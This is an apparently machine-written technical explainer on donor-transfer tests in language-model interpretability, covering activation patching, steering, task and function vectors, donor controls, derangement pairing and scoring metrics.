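# Donor-transfer tests for task vectors, function vectors and per-prompt steering

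## What is a donor-transfer test, and what can it tell apart?

A donor-transfer test is an experiment on a language model's internal activations. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, the donor, and records a vector of activations from partway through the computation. The researcher then runs the model on another prompt, the recipient, inserts the recorded vector, and checks how the answer changes. Most of the information comes from varying the donor. Suppose a vector recorded on a list of countries and their capitals makes the model name the capital of a new country in the recipient. If vectors from unrelated prompts and vectors of random numbers don't work as well, this suggests that the original vector carries the task. If either works equally well, the model may only be reacting to a disturbance.

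*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) uses the terms "donor" and "recipient". Other papers use "source" and "target", or "clean run" and "corrupted run", for much the same arrangement.

### Inside the model

The models in question are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a position, and processes the sequence through a stack of layers: 26 of them in Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model, and 80 in the largest Llama 2 from Meta. At each position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which has 2,304 entries in Gemma 2-2B. Every layer adds something to it. The additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and from a small network called a multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large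 Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the perceptron's output and a(ℓ, j) is the output of head j. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel: components that never touch each other directly still interact through it.

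The model turns the final vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token, so most of these experiments intervene there. Attention heads in later layers can still fetch information from the recipient's earlier tokens, so the recipient's text can still affect the output after an edit at the last token.

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a capable model answers "Yellow" (an example from *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023). Researchers call this ability in-context learning. The model's trained weights do not change while it processes the prompt, so whatever it picks up from the two examples must be held temporarily in its activations, where researchers look for it with donor-transfer tests.

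### Replacing an activation and adding to one

Activation patching replaces. At a chosen layer and position, the experimenter discards the recipient's activation and puts the donor's in its place:

h(recipient) ← h(donor)

A common donor-transfer test checks whether an activation from a clean prompt can restore the correct answer on a corrupted one. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) gives the clean prompt "Hot → Cold, Big → Small, Clean → ?" and the corrupted prompt "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?", in which the examples no longer show opposites. If the transferred activation restores the answer "Dirty", the activation at that site matters for the task.

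Activation steering adds. The recipient keeps its own activation and the experimenter puts a vector v on top, multiplied by a strength α:

h(recipient) ← h(recipient) + α·v

Patching in a vector and adding it can give different results. A patch may remove something the recipient needed at that position, while adding a vector leaves the recipient's own content in place, where it may interfere with what was added. Steering also requires choosing a strength α, which can take any value, whereas a patched activation has a size that the model produced on some prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026), for example, multiplies a function vector by 25 before adding it. Size alone affects the result. In *Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025), adding a vector at its raw length raised the probability of the correct answer by 68.2 percentage points, compared with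 41.8 for a version whose norm (the vector's length) was controlled.

### Task vectors, function vectors and per-prompt steering vectors

A task vector is one residual-stream activation from one prompt. Hendel and colleagues take a set of worked examples S, follow it with a dummy query x′ such as "Plum" and an arrow, and record the residual stream at that last arrow after layer L:

θ(S) = h(L) at the final "→" of [S, x′, →]

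They then run the model on the real query and an arrow, with no examples, and replace the arrow's activation at layer L with θ(S). The dummy query keeps the answer to the real query out of the vector, but the vector can still contain information about the dummy query itself, "Plum".

Todd and colleagues build a function vector from many prompts and only a few components. For each attention head they average the output at the last token over the prompts of task t, giving ā(ℓ, j; t). To find the heads that matter, they run the model on shuffled prompts, whose example answers no longer match their inputs, swap in one head's average output at a time, and measure how far the probability of the correct answer rises. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they keep the ten heads with the largest average effect. The function vector is the sum

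v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ, j; t), over the selected heads

and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream of a new prompt.

A per-prompt steering vector need not involve worked examples at all. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, work with LLaVA-v1.5, a model that takes an image and a text question together. For each input X they append two alternative completions, one showing the behaviour they want and one showing the behaviour they do not want, and subtract the resulting activations at the last token of a chosen layer:

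z(X) = h(X⁺) − h(X⁻)

For a request about something illegal, one completion treats the request as harmful and the other treats it as safe. For a question about money, one treats it as a matter for a financial expert and the other as a matter for an AI. The subtraction removes whatever the two runs have in common. Averaging z(X) over many inputs gives the ordinary shared steering vector, which is the natural baseline for any per-prompt vector.

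### What the vector might contain

Three hypotheses compete over any vector of this sort. Its useful content may be instance-specific, and help only the prompt it came from. It may be task-shared, and help any prompt of the same task. Or it may be generic: the vector pushes the model towards an answer, and where the push came from makes no difference. A schematic formula keeps them straight. For a vector recorded on prompt i of task t, write

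v(t, i) = g + τ(t) + π(t, i)

with g the generic part, τ(t) the task part and π(t, i) the prompt part.

This three-part split is a way to organise the argument, not an established fact about models. Let g be the mean of all the vectors over all the tasks, τ(t) the difference between the mean for task t and g, and π(t, i) the remainder. Any collection of vectors can be split this way, including a random one. Whether the three parts have separate effects on behaviour is an empirical question, and they may not, because the layers above the edit are nonlinear. A part that has no effect when inserted alone may have a large effect when combined with the others.

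In the formula, the leftovers π(t, i) sum to zero over the prompts of a single task, so the task's average vector is g + τ(t). A function vector is an average, so it has already lost most of what was specific to any one prompt. Whether a vector holds content specific to one prompt is therefore an open question mainly for task vectors and per-prompt steering vectors.

We can distinguish the hypotheses by drawing donors from different places. In the table, a vector "works" if it moves the recipient towards the answer that the recipient's own vector would have produced.

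| Useful content is | Own donor | Same-task donor | Other-task donor | Random donor of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-specific | Works | Fails, or brings in the donor's answer | Fails | Fails |
| Task-shared | Works | Works about as well as the own donor | Fails, or brings in the donor's task | Fails |
| Generic | Works | Works | Works | Works if only size matters; fails if the push needs a particular direction |

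A gap between own and same-task donors indicates a prompt-specific part, and a gap between same-task and other-task donors indicates a task-specific part. In patching, replacing an activation with itself changes nothing, so the "own donor" must be a fuller version of the recipient prompt, such as the same query with more examples before it.

The outcome in the generic row can occur in practice. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) added function vectors to two models and compared them with other directions of the same size. A Llama model tested on English-to-Spanish translation responded selectively to that task's direction, while a Qwen model tested on present-to-past conversion responded to several structured directions. An experimenter who had tried only the correct vector on Qwen could easily have mistaken its success for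 a task-specific effect.

More than one row can also apply to the same model. Wessel used a toy task in which the model completes three-token patterns of arbitrary words under one of two rules, ABA (the third token repeats the first) or ABB (it repeats the second). One experiment copied the output of a few attention heads from donor prompts with ten examples into recipient prompts with one. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on ABA reached 83% whether the donor used the same words as the recipient or entirely different ones, as the task-shared row predicts. But donors with different words produced only 69% of the effect of matching donors in Gemma 2-2B, and only 52% in Qwen 3-4B. The heads in those two models seem to carry both the rule and something about the particular words, in proportions that differ by model.

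### One vector, two recipients

One donor-transfer test uses the donor prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →". The experimenter records the residual stream at the final arrow, in some middle layer, and patches it into the bare prompt "Italy →".

If the model answers "Rome", the transfer has worked. Because both prompts use the same task, "Rome" is both the recipient's correct answer and the result of applying the donor's task to the recipient's input. If the model answers "Lima", the patch has carried over the donor's literal answer, so the vector holds the result of the donor's computation, either instead of the rule or as well as it. If the model outputs a comma or a stray fragment, the edit broke something.

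The answer "Rome" is stronger evidence of the vector's effect when the model was unlikely to give that answer without it. Across six tasks, Todd and colleagues found that GPT-J without any vector answered 5.5% of bare prompts correctly, but 39.1% of shuffled ones. Because a shuffled prompt leaves the model much closer to the right answer, a fairly crude intervention might be enough to produce it. The effect can also appear outside the arrow format. GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and cheese, but with Amsterdam when the country-to-capital function vector was added. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) uses an even barer recipient prompt, ":France:", and puts the vector at the first colon.

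If the same vector is patched into "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", the answer "dirty" is the recipient's own correct answer and means that the vector did not displace the antonym task. "Lima" is again the donor's literal answer. The donor's task has no correct answer for this input, because "clean" has no capital.

A task-shared vector might produce just some capital city here. When Todd and colleagues converted the country-to-capital function vector directly into vocabulary, the top tokens were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, so such a vector can favour the whole category without selecting a member. Kim's measure of task type detects this kind of shift by adding up the probabilities of 50 food words after a patch from a name-to-food prompt into a name-to-sport prompt. A rise in that sum shows that the vector carries the type of answer, but not that the model worked out the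 right food for the name.

To see the donor's task carried out on the recipient's input, the experimenter needs two tasks that accept the same inputs and give different answers. Wessel's two rules, ABA and ABB, both fit a bare prompt with only the tokens A and B, and the model almost never followed either rule on it unaided (1% for ABA, 8% for ABB). It answered A in 56% of cases after a patch from an ABA donor and B in 73% after a patch from an ABB donor. The recipient text was the same each time, so the difference in the answer came from the donor.

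The result of a patch depends on the layer as well as the donor. In *Look Before You Leap*, Variengien and Winsor (2023) gave models short stories followed by a question, and replaced the residual stream at the last token with one from a prompt with a different story and question. Suppose the donor asks for the city and the recipient asks for the main character's name. Under the pattern they found in Pythia-2.8b, a patch before layer 13 would leave the recipient's answer unchanged, so the model would give the name. At layers 15 and 16, it would answer the donor's question from the recipient's story, giving that story's city. After layer 27, it would give the city of the donor's story. An experimenter who tried only one layer could therefore report any of these three outcomes. Zhao's caution about failed patches also applies here. A failure does not prove the activation irrelevant, because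 the donor's value may not fit the recipient's context, or the model may have a second route to the same behaviour.

Broken output is the least informative result, and it is easy to miss because a score that counts only correct answers records it as an ordinary failure. Parekh and colleagues therefore rate response quality separately from the behaviour they are steering. They also steer with random vectors of the same length as the real one to see how much damage noise of that size causes. If both the real and random vectors break the output, the steering strength was probably too high for the test to favour any of the three hypotheses.

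## How are donors chosen, paired and scored?

In a donor-transfer test, the experimenter records a vector on every donor prompt, chooses the layer and strength, assigns a donor to each recipient, inserts the vectors, and scores the answers. Choosing the layer and strength requires a separate set of prompts. A search over 30 layers and ten strengths will probably find some setting that looks good by luck, and using the same prompts for the final score would inflate the result.

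In their function-vector experiments, Shih and colleagues first divided the word pairs. They used 45 prompts to build each vector, another 32 to choose the layer and strength, and 64 prompts not used in either step for the final comparison. They fixed the scoring rule before looking at the results of that comparison. Because they deliberately kept the settings that steered well, the experiment shows how successful vectors behave but provides little evidence of how often vectors succeed.

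A self-patch is worth running before any real transfer. It copies the recipient's own activation back into the same place, which should change nothing unless the code is faulty. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried to pass activations from a small model to a larger one through a learned linear map. With its own activations reinserted, the larger model's answers contained the correct one on 8.84% of questions, exactly the rate without any intervention.

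Rounding can also distort vectors, especially those that are small differences between large activations. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a paper about models made by merging several fine-tuned ones, Zhu (2026) recomputed one such difference with 32-bit numbers and found that 75–90% of the 16-bit value was rounding error.

### The donor ladder

The four kinds of donor form a ladder: random, other-task, same-task, own. Each shares more with the recipient than the one before it.

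A random donor tests whether any vector of the right size would work. When Zhang and Xin inserted random vectors with the same norm as the larger model's own activations, that model's score dropped to zero, so size alone was not enough there. But random vectors are a weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector barely points along any of the few directions in which real activations vary most.

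Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, used harder controls. Their prompts present a false claim, such as that grass is purple, either as definite or as an unverified rumour. They estimated an "authority" direction in the activations, then swapped the activations' components along that direction between the two versions of a prompt. Random directions had almost no effect, but differences between pairs of real activations, with the authority component removed, were stronger controls. The authority direction had only 2.9 times the effect of the strongest such control in Llama, and 2.2 times in OLMo.

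An other-task donor comes from a real prompt for a different task, in the same format and at the same kind of position, just before the model answers. If it works as well as a same-task donor, the vector may carry only the instruction to give a one-word answer now. A same-task donor also matches the task, so it differs from the own donor only in which prompt it comes from.

Comparing a prompt's own vector with a random one gives the largest gap, but that gap could come from information about the prompt, the task or the format. Donors between these two extremes help distinguish the three explanations.

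Some experiments need extra donors that share one specific thing with the recipient. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) moved an attention head's output from prompts about adding clock times into prompts about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. A donor that required the same computation as the recipient, but was worded differently, raised it by 1.338, so the patch must have carried something broader than addition. Quirke also included donors that share the answer string but not the computation, to detect vectors that only make a familiar answer more likely.

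### Pairing by derangement

The simplest way to give every recipient another prompt's vector is to shuffle the recorded vectors so that no prompt keeps its own, which is called a derangement. Each vector is still used exactly once, so the average vector length and the mix of answers in the donor pool stay the same.

*Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) applies the same idea to training. Its main model learns to complete computer-aided design programs from a header that states the design intent. A control model trains on the same headers equally often, but each header is paired with a program other than its own. Any difference between the two models has to come from the link between header and program.

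An ordinary random shuffle is not quite good enough. Each of n prompts has a 1/n chance of receiving its own vector, so on average one prompt does, whatever n is. The probability that none does is

1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

An experimenter can reshuffle until no prompt keeps its own vector, which takes 2.7 attempts on average.

A random shuffle leaves an average of one prompt with its own vector, which hardly matters among 400 prompts. It matters more when the experimenter shuffles within small groups, for instance to keep prompts of similar length together, because each group then keeps an average of one. With 400 prompts in 40 groups of ten, about 40 prompts, or a tenth of the total, will keep their own vectors. A prompt alone in its group always keeps its own. Zhang and Xin shuffled within groups of equal prompt length, and 13 of their 396 prompts had no partner and kept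 their own vectors. Their stricter version drops those 13. Zhu also binned prompts by length, and fixed the derangement before running the experiment.

Here is an invented set of six prompts with two tasks, capitals and antonyms. Each donor column is a derangement.

| Recipient's query | Correct answer | Same-task donor | Other-task donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Japan | hot |
| Japan | Tokyo | Peru | big |
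| Peru | Lima | France | clean |
| hot | cold | big | Peru |
| big | small | clean | France |
| clean | dirty | hot | Japan |

The other-task column has a stricter rule, that no prompt may receive a vector from any prompt in its own task. This is impossible if one task supplies more than half of the prompts. With three or more tasks, it's better to rotate the pairings so that every task donates to every other. Otherwise the other-task score may depend on one unusually good or bad pairing.

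Donor pairing needs more care when a task has few possible answers. In a yes/no task where half the answers are "yes", a same-task derangement will give about half of the recipients a donor whose answer matches their own. A vector that carries only the word "yes" or "no" would then push those recipients towards the correct answer, which could be mistaken for partial evidence of task-shared content. Requiring donor and recipient answers to differ prevents this, because a copied answer is then always wrong, while a transferred task still gives the right one.

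Under this rule, every donor also carries a wrong answer, which may outweigh useful task content. It therefore helps to run same-answer donors too and report them separately. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) lists the lack of such donors among its limitations. Its foreign donors usually had a different target word, so their failure could be due to the word or to its context.

When the donor comes from a different task, it can be better to choose one whose answer matches the recipient's. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) test models on sets of four questions that cross two rules with two situations, so that changing either the rule or the situation changes the answer. They use these sets to study behaviour, but the sets would also suit donor tests. For example, suppose rule 1 gives "yes" in situation A and "no" in situation B, and rule 2 gives the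 reverse. If the recipient applies rule 2 to A and the donor applies rule 1 to B, both answers are "no". The output stays "no" if only the donor's answer carries over, but changes to "yes" if the donor's rule carries over, because the model then applies rule 1 to A.

### Length, position and leaked answers

A longer vector usually disturbs the model more, so a comparison between donors should hold length fixed. In steering, an equal-norm control multiplies the comparison vector by whatever factor gives it the tested vector's length. For per-prompt vectors, the experimenter can exchange directions and let every prompt keep its own length:

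v′(i) = ‖v(i)‖ · v(σ(i)) / ‖v(σ(i))‖

Here σ is the derangement and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The opposite swap combines the prompt's own direction with the donor's length to measure how much length contributes by itself.

With patching, how much the model is disturbed depends on the distance between the donor's activation and the one it replaces, so a random control should move the recipient's activation by the same distance. *RouteVerify* (2026) matches this distance separately at each layer and position, because two patches that cover the same number of tokens can move the activations by very different amounts.

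Rescaling a vector does not make it work if it points in the wrong direction. In Zhang and Xin's failed transfer, the translated vectors had a mean length of about 0.85, compared with about 68.70 for the larger model's own activations. Correcting this mismatch, a plausible cause of the failure, raised the share of responses containing the correct answer only from 0.25% to 0.76%, still far below the 8.84% without intervention.

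*PRISM* (2026), which steers models that call external tools, gives its control directions the same displacement as the tested direction and does not tune a strength for each. This is the right way to compare directions, but it doesn't show how well a control would have done at its own best strength.

When prompts differ in length, matching positions by number can pair unrelated tokens. The seventh token may be an arrow in one prompt and half a word in another, so experimenters usually align positions by role ("the final arrow"). *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, cuts the donor's activations to the recipient's length and copies over the positions they share. This runs without error even if the tokens don't correspond. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) blends in activations from a deranged donor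 at every position up to the donor's end and leaves later positions untouched, so a short donor disturbs less of a long recipient. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* avoids the problem by using only pairs with equal token length.

Sometimes a donor has no activation at the required position. *RouteVerify* records these cases as missing, not as zero, because a zero would look like a failed transfer. In one comparison with eight-token stretches, 278 pairs had usable paired donors but only 265 had usable matched donors from elsewhere. The paper uses only pairs with both kinds of donor when it compares conditions.

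A donor prompt may also contain the recipient's answer. If it lists "Italy → Rome" and the recipient asks about Italy, the output "Rome" is not evidence that the capital-city task transferred. Using separate word pairs for donors and recipients prevents this. Answer labels can leak too. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) randomises whether the desired option is A or B when it builds a vector, since otherwise the vector might just encode a letter. In their cross-task experiments, Shih, Winnicki and Cao used colours as the answers for one task and materials for the other, with no word in common, so a colour donor could not supply the name of a material.

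### Turning outputs into a score

The plainest score is the share of correct answers, but it misses any change too small to alter the model's first choice. Many experiments therefore use a margin:

M = log p(target) − log p(alternative)

The effect of an intervention on prompt i is the change in this margin, Δ(i). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends using at least one such score, because patching effects tend to add up in logits (the model's raw scores for each token) and not in probabilities. For example, if only two answers are possible, raising the target's log-odds by 2 increases its probability by 1.6 percentage points when the log-odds start at −6, and by 38 points when they start at 0.

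The choice of metric can change a conclusion. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a ratio for how strongly the effect concentrates on the last token of the subject's name. The ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 by logit difference.

A margin can rise without the target becoming more likely. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, the same-item patch raised the margin in Gemma-2-2B by 3.89, but 3.72 of that came from the wrong answer falling. It makes sense to report the target's change and the wrong answer's change separately. Quirke also requires the answers' ranking to change before calling a result a transfer.

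To compare models, experimenters divide by the effect of a reference intervention. Shih and colleagues used a strong one: they replaced the activation at the last token with the correct prompt's activation at the chosen layer and every later one. With G(i) as the gain from this reference, the normalised effect is

E = mean of Δ(i) / mean of G(i)

E is 0 when the vector has no effect on average and 1 when it matches the reference. It can exceed 1, because the reference is not an upper bound, and it is negative when the vector pushes towards the alternative.

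Averaging the per-prompt ratios can give a very different score from dividing the average gains. In an invented example with two prompts, the vector gains 1.0 and the reference 2.0 on the first, while the vector gains 0.3 and the reference only 0.01 on the second. The ratios are 0.5 and 30, which average 15.25, almost entirely because of the prompt on which the reference hardly worked. Averaging before dividing, which gives a ratio of means, yields 1.3/2.01, or 0.65. Zhu's paper requires a ratio of means for its measurements.

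Even a ratio of means becomes unreliable when the average reference gain is small. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* reports normalised scores of −4.16 for foreign donors in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −2.27 in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Qwen's score is lower even though its margin fell by less (7.27, against 8.30 for Gemma), because its denominator is smaller (about 1.7, against 3.7). For this reason, raw changes should appear alongside normalised scores.

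Studies guard against a tiny denominator in several ways. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* includes only items with a positive reference gap, which keeps the score meaningful but limits the finding to items that already showed the effect. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a gap of exactly zero with one. This avoids division by zero, but a gap of 0.001 still multiplies the effect by a thousand. Shih and colleagues resampled their prompts 2,000 times and confirmed that the average reference gain was positive in every resample.

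Some tasks have no correct answer. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies the numbers that models pick when any number is acceptable, and scores how far the output moves towards the donor's own distribution of answers:

F = 1 − Σ JS(patched, donor) / Σ JS(recipient, donor)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. F is 1 if the patch reproduces the donor's distribution and negative if it moves the output further from it. F should not be used in place of E, because a vector that carries only the task would make the recipient give its own correct answer, and could score high on E and low on F.

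Averages over several tasks may also mix different kinds of answer. In Li and colleagues' results, early layers appeared to matter more for mathematics than for encyclopedia text. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the effect changed from +0.025 to −0.025 when they left out whitespace tokens, which the model had to predict more often in the mathematical texts. A donor experiment in which some tasks end in numbers and others in words could mislead in the same way, so researchers should report results for each task separately.

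### Chance, reused donors and sample size

A permutation test can check whether the pairing matters. If all vectors of a task were interchangeable, the original pairing would be nothing special, and random reassignments would often score as well. The experimenter computes the score for the original pairing and for B random ones, and counts how many of the B score at least as high:

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

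Derangements, which give every prompt another prompt's vector, are right for estimating the size of the own-donor advantage. The permutation test should draw from all shuffles, including those in which some prompts keep their own vector, because all shuffles are equally likely under the null hypothesis. With 99 reassignments, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01.

A control can shuffle labels instead of donors. Shih, Winnicki and Cao exchanged several directions at once between high- and low-authority prompts. Their score (half the share of the authority gap that the exchange closed) rose from 0.33 with one direction to 0.69 with two and 0.84 with four. They then built 99 control sets with shuffled authority labels. All 99 did at least as well as the real set with two directions, and 66 did with four, giving p-values of 1.00 and 0.67. The extra directions influenced the answer, but there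 was no sign that this depended on authority. A handful of random vectors is too few for such a calculation, and *PRISM* states that its three are comparators, not a significance test.

Reusing donors reduces the amount of independent evidence. If ten donors each serve 20 recipients, there are 200 results, but one unusual donor affects 20 of them. *RouteVerify* therefore reports both its 290 pairs and the 235 source components they came from. Shih, Winnicki and Cao had 400 pairs of colour prompts about only 36 subjects, and resampled whole subjects for their confidence intervals to keep related results together. In another experiment, they gave every recipient eight donors and averaged over them before resampling. Those intervals do not include the uncertainty from drawing new donors.

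A single derangement uses each donor only once. Ten derangements of 50 prompts produce 500 runs, all from the same 50 prompts. The extra runs make the result depend less on which prompts happened to be paired, but they cannot show whether it would hold for other prompts.

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) uses 50 trials for its main claims and ten for each of 56 task pairs, and warns against reading much into the difference between 80% and 90%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, runs from 49% to 94% for eight successes in ten trials and from 67% to 89% for 40 in 50. Steering needs large samples because its effects are uneven. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found a positive average effect for all seven prompt types tested, but results varied widely between samples and were often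 the opposite of what was intended.

Testing many combinations of layer, task and donor will produce some large gaps by chance. *PRISM* adjusts for 174 comparisons, and after this adjustment the intervals around two effects of 8.39 and 8.92 percentage points include zero.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a steering experiment on one task gives these normalised effects. All the numbers are invented.

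| Donor | Normalised effect | Gain over the row below |
|---|---|---|
| Own | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Same-task | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Other-task | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Random, equal norm | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| No vector | 0.00 | n/a |

The largest gap, 0.57, is between other-task and same-task donors, so most of the benefit depends on having the right task. The own donor adds another 0.08. If that gap is real, something about the individual prompt also helps. An other-task vector outscores a random one by 0.10, perhaps because it comes from a prompt in the same format.

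The 0.08 gap is also the hardest to establish. If the difference between own and same-task effects has a standard deviation of 0.40 across prompts, about 200 independent recipients are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.08 at the 5% significance level. With 50 recipients, the test would usually miss a prompt-specific part of this size.

The percentages in the last column (10% prompt, 71% task, and the rest generic) are contrasts between experiments, not amounts of anything inside the vector. An other-task donor lacks the right task and also brings a wrong one, which may hurt performance, so the 0.57 combines both effects. Similarly, a same-task donor may bring a wrong answer, so part of the 0.08 could be interference from the donor rather than information that only the prompt's own vector has.

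The shares also depend on the scale. Suppose the vector supplies an internal push s, and the effect levels off as s grows, following 1 − e^(−s). The effects of 0.80 and 0.72 then correspond to pushes of 1.61 and 1.27. The gap between own and same-task donors is 21% of the total push, compared with 10% of the total effect.

The gap also doesn't show what the prompt part would do alone. To test that, the experimenter could subtract the task's average vector from the own vector and insert only the remainder. Suppose the average alone scores 0.72, the remainder alone scores 0, both together score 0.80, and inserting neither scores 0. The remainder then adds 0.08, but only when combined with the average. Zhu's study of merged models isolates what two changes do together beyond the sum of their separate effects. At every layer, it takes the result with both changes, subtracts the result with each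 one alone, and adds the result with neither. Here that gives 0.80 − 0.72 − 0 + 0 = 0.08, which is the own donor's entire advantage.

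## Does a vector from one prompt work on another prompt of the same task?

A vector from one prompt often works on another prompt of the same task if the task is simple and has one-word answers. Hendel and colleagues gave the first broad demonstration in 2023 by patching vectors recorded after a dummy query into prompts with no examples. They tried 18 tasks, including translation, verb tenses and country capitals, on seven models: three sizes of LLaMA, three of Pythia, and GPT-J. They chose the layer using a separate development set.

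On average across tasks, the patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with real examples in the prompt. Without the patch, accuracy was 10–20%. Individual results varied widely.

| Model and task | No examples | Patched vector | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, country to capital | 19% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-J, next letter of the alphabet | 16% | 100% | 86% |
| GPT-J, uppercase to lowercase | 0% | 46% | 100% |
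| Pythia 2.8B, English to Spanish | 10% | 26% | 76% |
| LLaMA 30B, first item of a list | 96% | 98% | 100% |

The list task provides almost no evidence for transfer, because LLaMA 30B outputs the first item when given only the list and an arrow. The capital task provides much better evidence. The vector did better than real examples on the next-letter task.

### Why one activation can be enough

An activation recorded just after "Plum" helps the model answer "Rome" for "Italy" because the patch changes only the activation at the arrow, and later layers can still read the untouched tokens of "Italy". The vector therefore only has to supply the task. The patch overwrites what the model had computed at the arrow, so any other token could be used in its place, as Hendel and colleagues point out.

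The result depends on the layer, as it did in Variengien and Winsor's experiment. An early activation does not yet encode the task shown in the examples, and a late one may already encode the donor's answer for "Plum". In the LLaMA models, accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer regardless of model size.

Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the donor's query instead of using a dummy, but this worked poorly. To see how much the vector depends on the prompt, they recorded 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each with different examples and a different dummy query. The vectors formed a separate cluster for each task when plotted with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional points on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours close. Histograms of the distances between the original vectors also showed that vectors from the same task were closer together than vectors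 from different tasks.

They concluded that neither the examples nor the dummy query influences the vector much. That is fair as a statement about distance, but the remaining differences could still affect the answer, because a small change in a direction that later layers respond to may matter more than a large change in one they ignore.

The accuracy figures can't settle this either, because the main experiment used only same-task donors and has no own-donor score for comparison. The missing 10–20% of accuracy may not all be prompt-specific. When a model has real examples in its prompt, its later layers can attend to them, while the patched model has only the vector. This advantage may be small, since a patched vector mostly overrode the examples when Hendel and colleagues set the two in conflict, but the main experiment does not measure it.

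### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues first built something close to a task vector by averaging GPT-J's residual stream at the last token over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to bare prompts at layer 12, the model produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they then used individual attention heads, which they selected by their effect on shuffled prompts.

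A head that carries only the format should have almost no effect on a shuffled prompt, which already has the format. In GPT-J, the ten best heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, and from the last token they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads for every task. In Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, they used 100 of 5,120 heads.

Across six tasks, adding the function vector to bare prompts raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so they show roughly what share of its existing ability the vector recovers. Accuracy again varied widely by task, with GPT-J reaching 83.2% on capitals and 19.7% on past tenses. On 34 further tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%. Changing the prompt's format weakened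 the effect but did not remove it.

Todd and colleagues decoded capital cities from one function vector, which suggests that such vectors might only make a class of words more likely. To test this, they built a new vector for each task that matched only the original's top 100 decoded tokens and their probabilities. If favouring those words were enough, the new vector should have worked about as well as the original. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% on antonyms but only from 83.2% to 58.1% on capitals, so favouring the right words may account for a good part of the effect on capitals.

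In a small enough model, content shared across the task's prompts may account for all of a vector's effect. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that vectors inserted into GPT-2 small never make it give the prompt's own answer. However, GPT-2's best head for capitals favours capitals in general. Capitals in the example prompts had a median rank of 9 in the vocabulary, and capitals that appeared in neither the prompts nor the held-out set had a median rank of 34, compared with about 21,000 for unrelated words. The shared content therefore covers only the category of the answer. The vectors from Gemma 2 did not behave this way.

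### What averaging hides

Hendel's vector and Todd's are often cited together as evidence that models compress a task into one vector, but they differ as evidence about prompt-specific content. Todd's vector is an average over prompts, which removes most of that content. If the prompt-specific parts of 100 vectors are unrelated to each other and similar in length, their average is about a tenth as long as a single one. Averaging fully preserves anything the prompts share, including their format.

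The averaged function vector's 57.5% accuracy shows that task information is enough to produce many correct answers, but it doesn't show that the heads carry no useful information about the individual prompt. A model whose heads carry only the task could yield the same averaged vector, with the same accuracy, as a model whose heads also carry details of the current query that help it answer. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to compare the effect of a prompt's own unaveraged vector with that of one from another prompt of the same task.

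*Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models' In-Context Learning* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few papers that directly compare averaged and unaveraged vectors. The averaged vector did better on all five categorisation tests in LLaMA-7B, by margins ranging from one percentage point to seven (62% against 55%). This suggests that the prompt-specific part of a vector is mostly noise in these tasks. But neither kind of vector worked well, so the result may not carry over to tasks where transfer succeeds. The paper also describes Hendel's original vector as an average over samples, while Hendel's paper defines it from one set of examples and one dummy query. The 80–90% result is evidence about single prompts only if it came from the procedure Hendel's paper defines.

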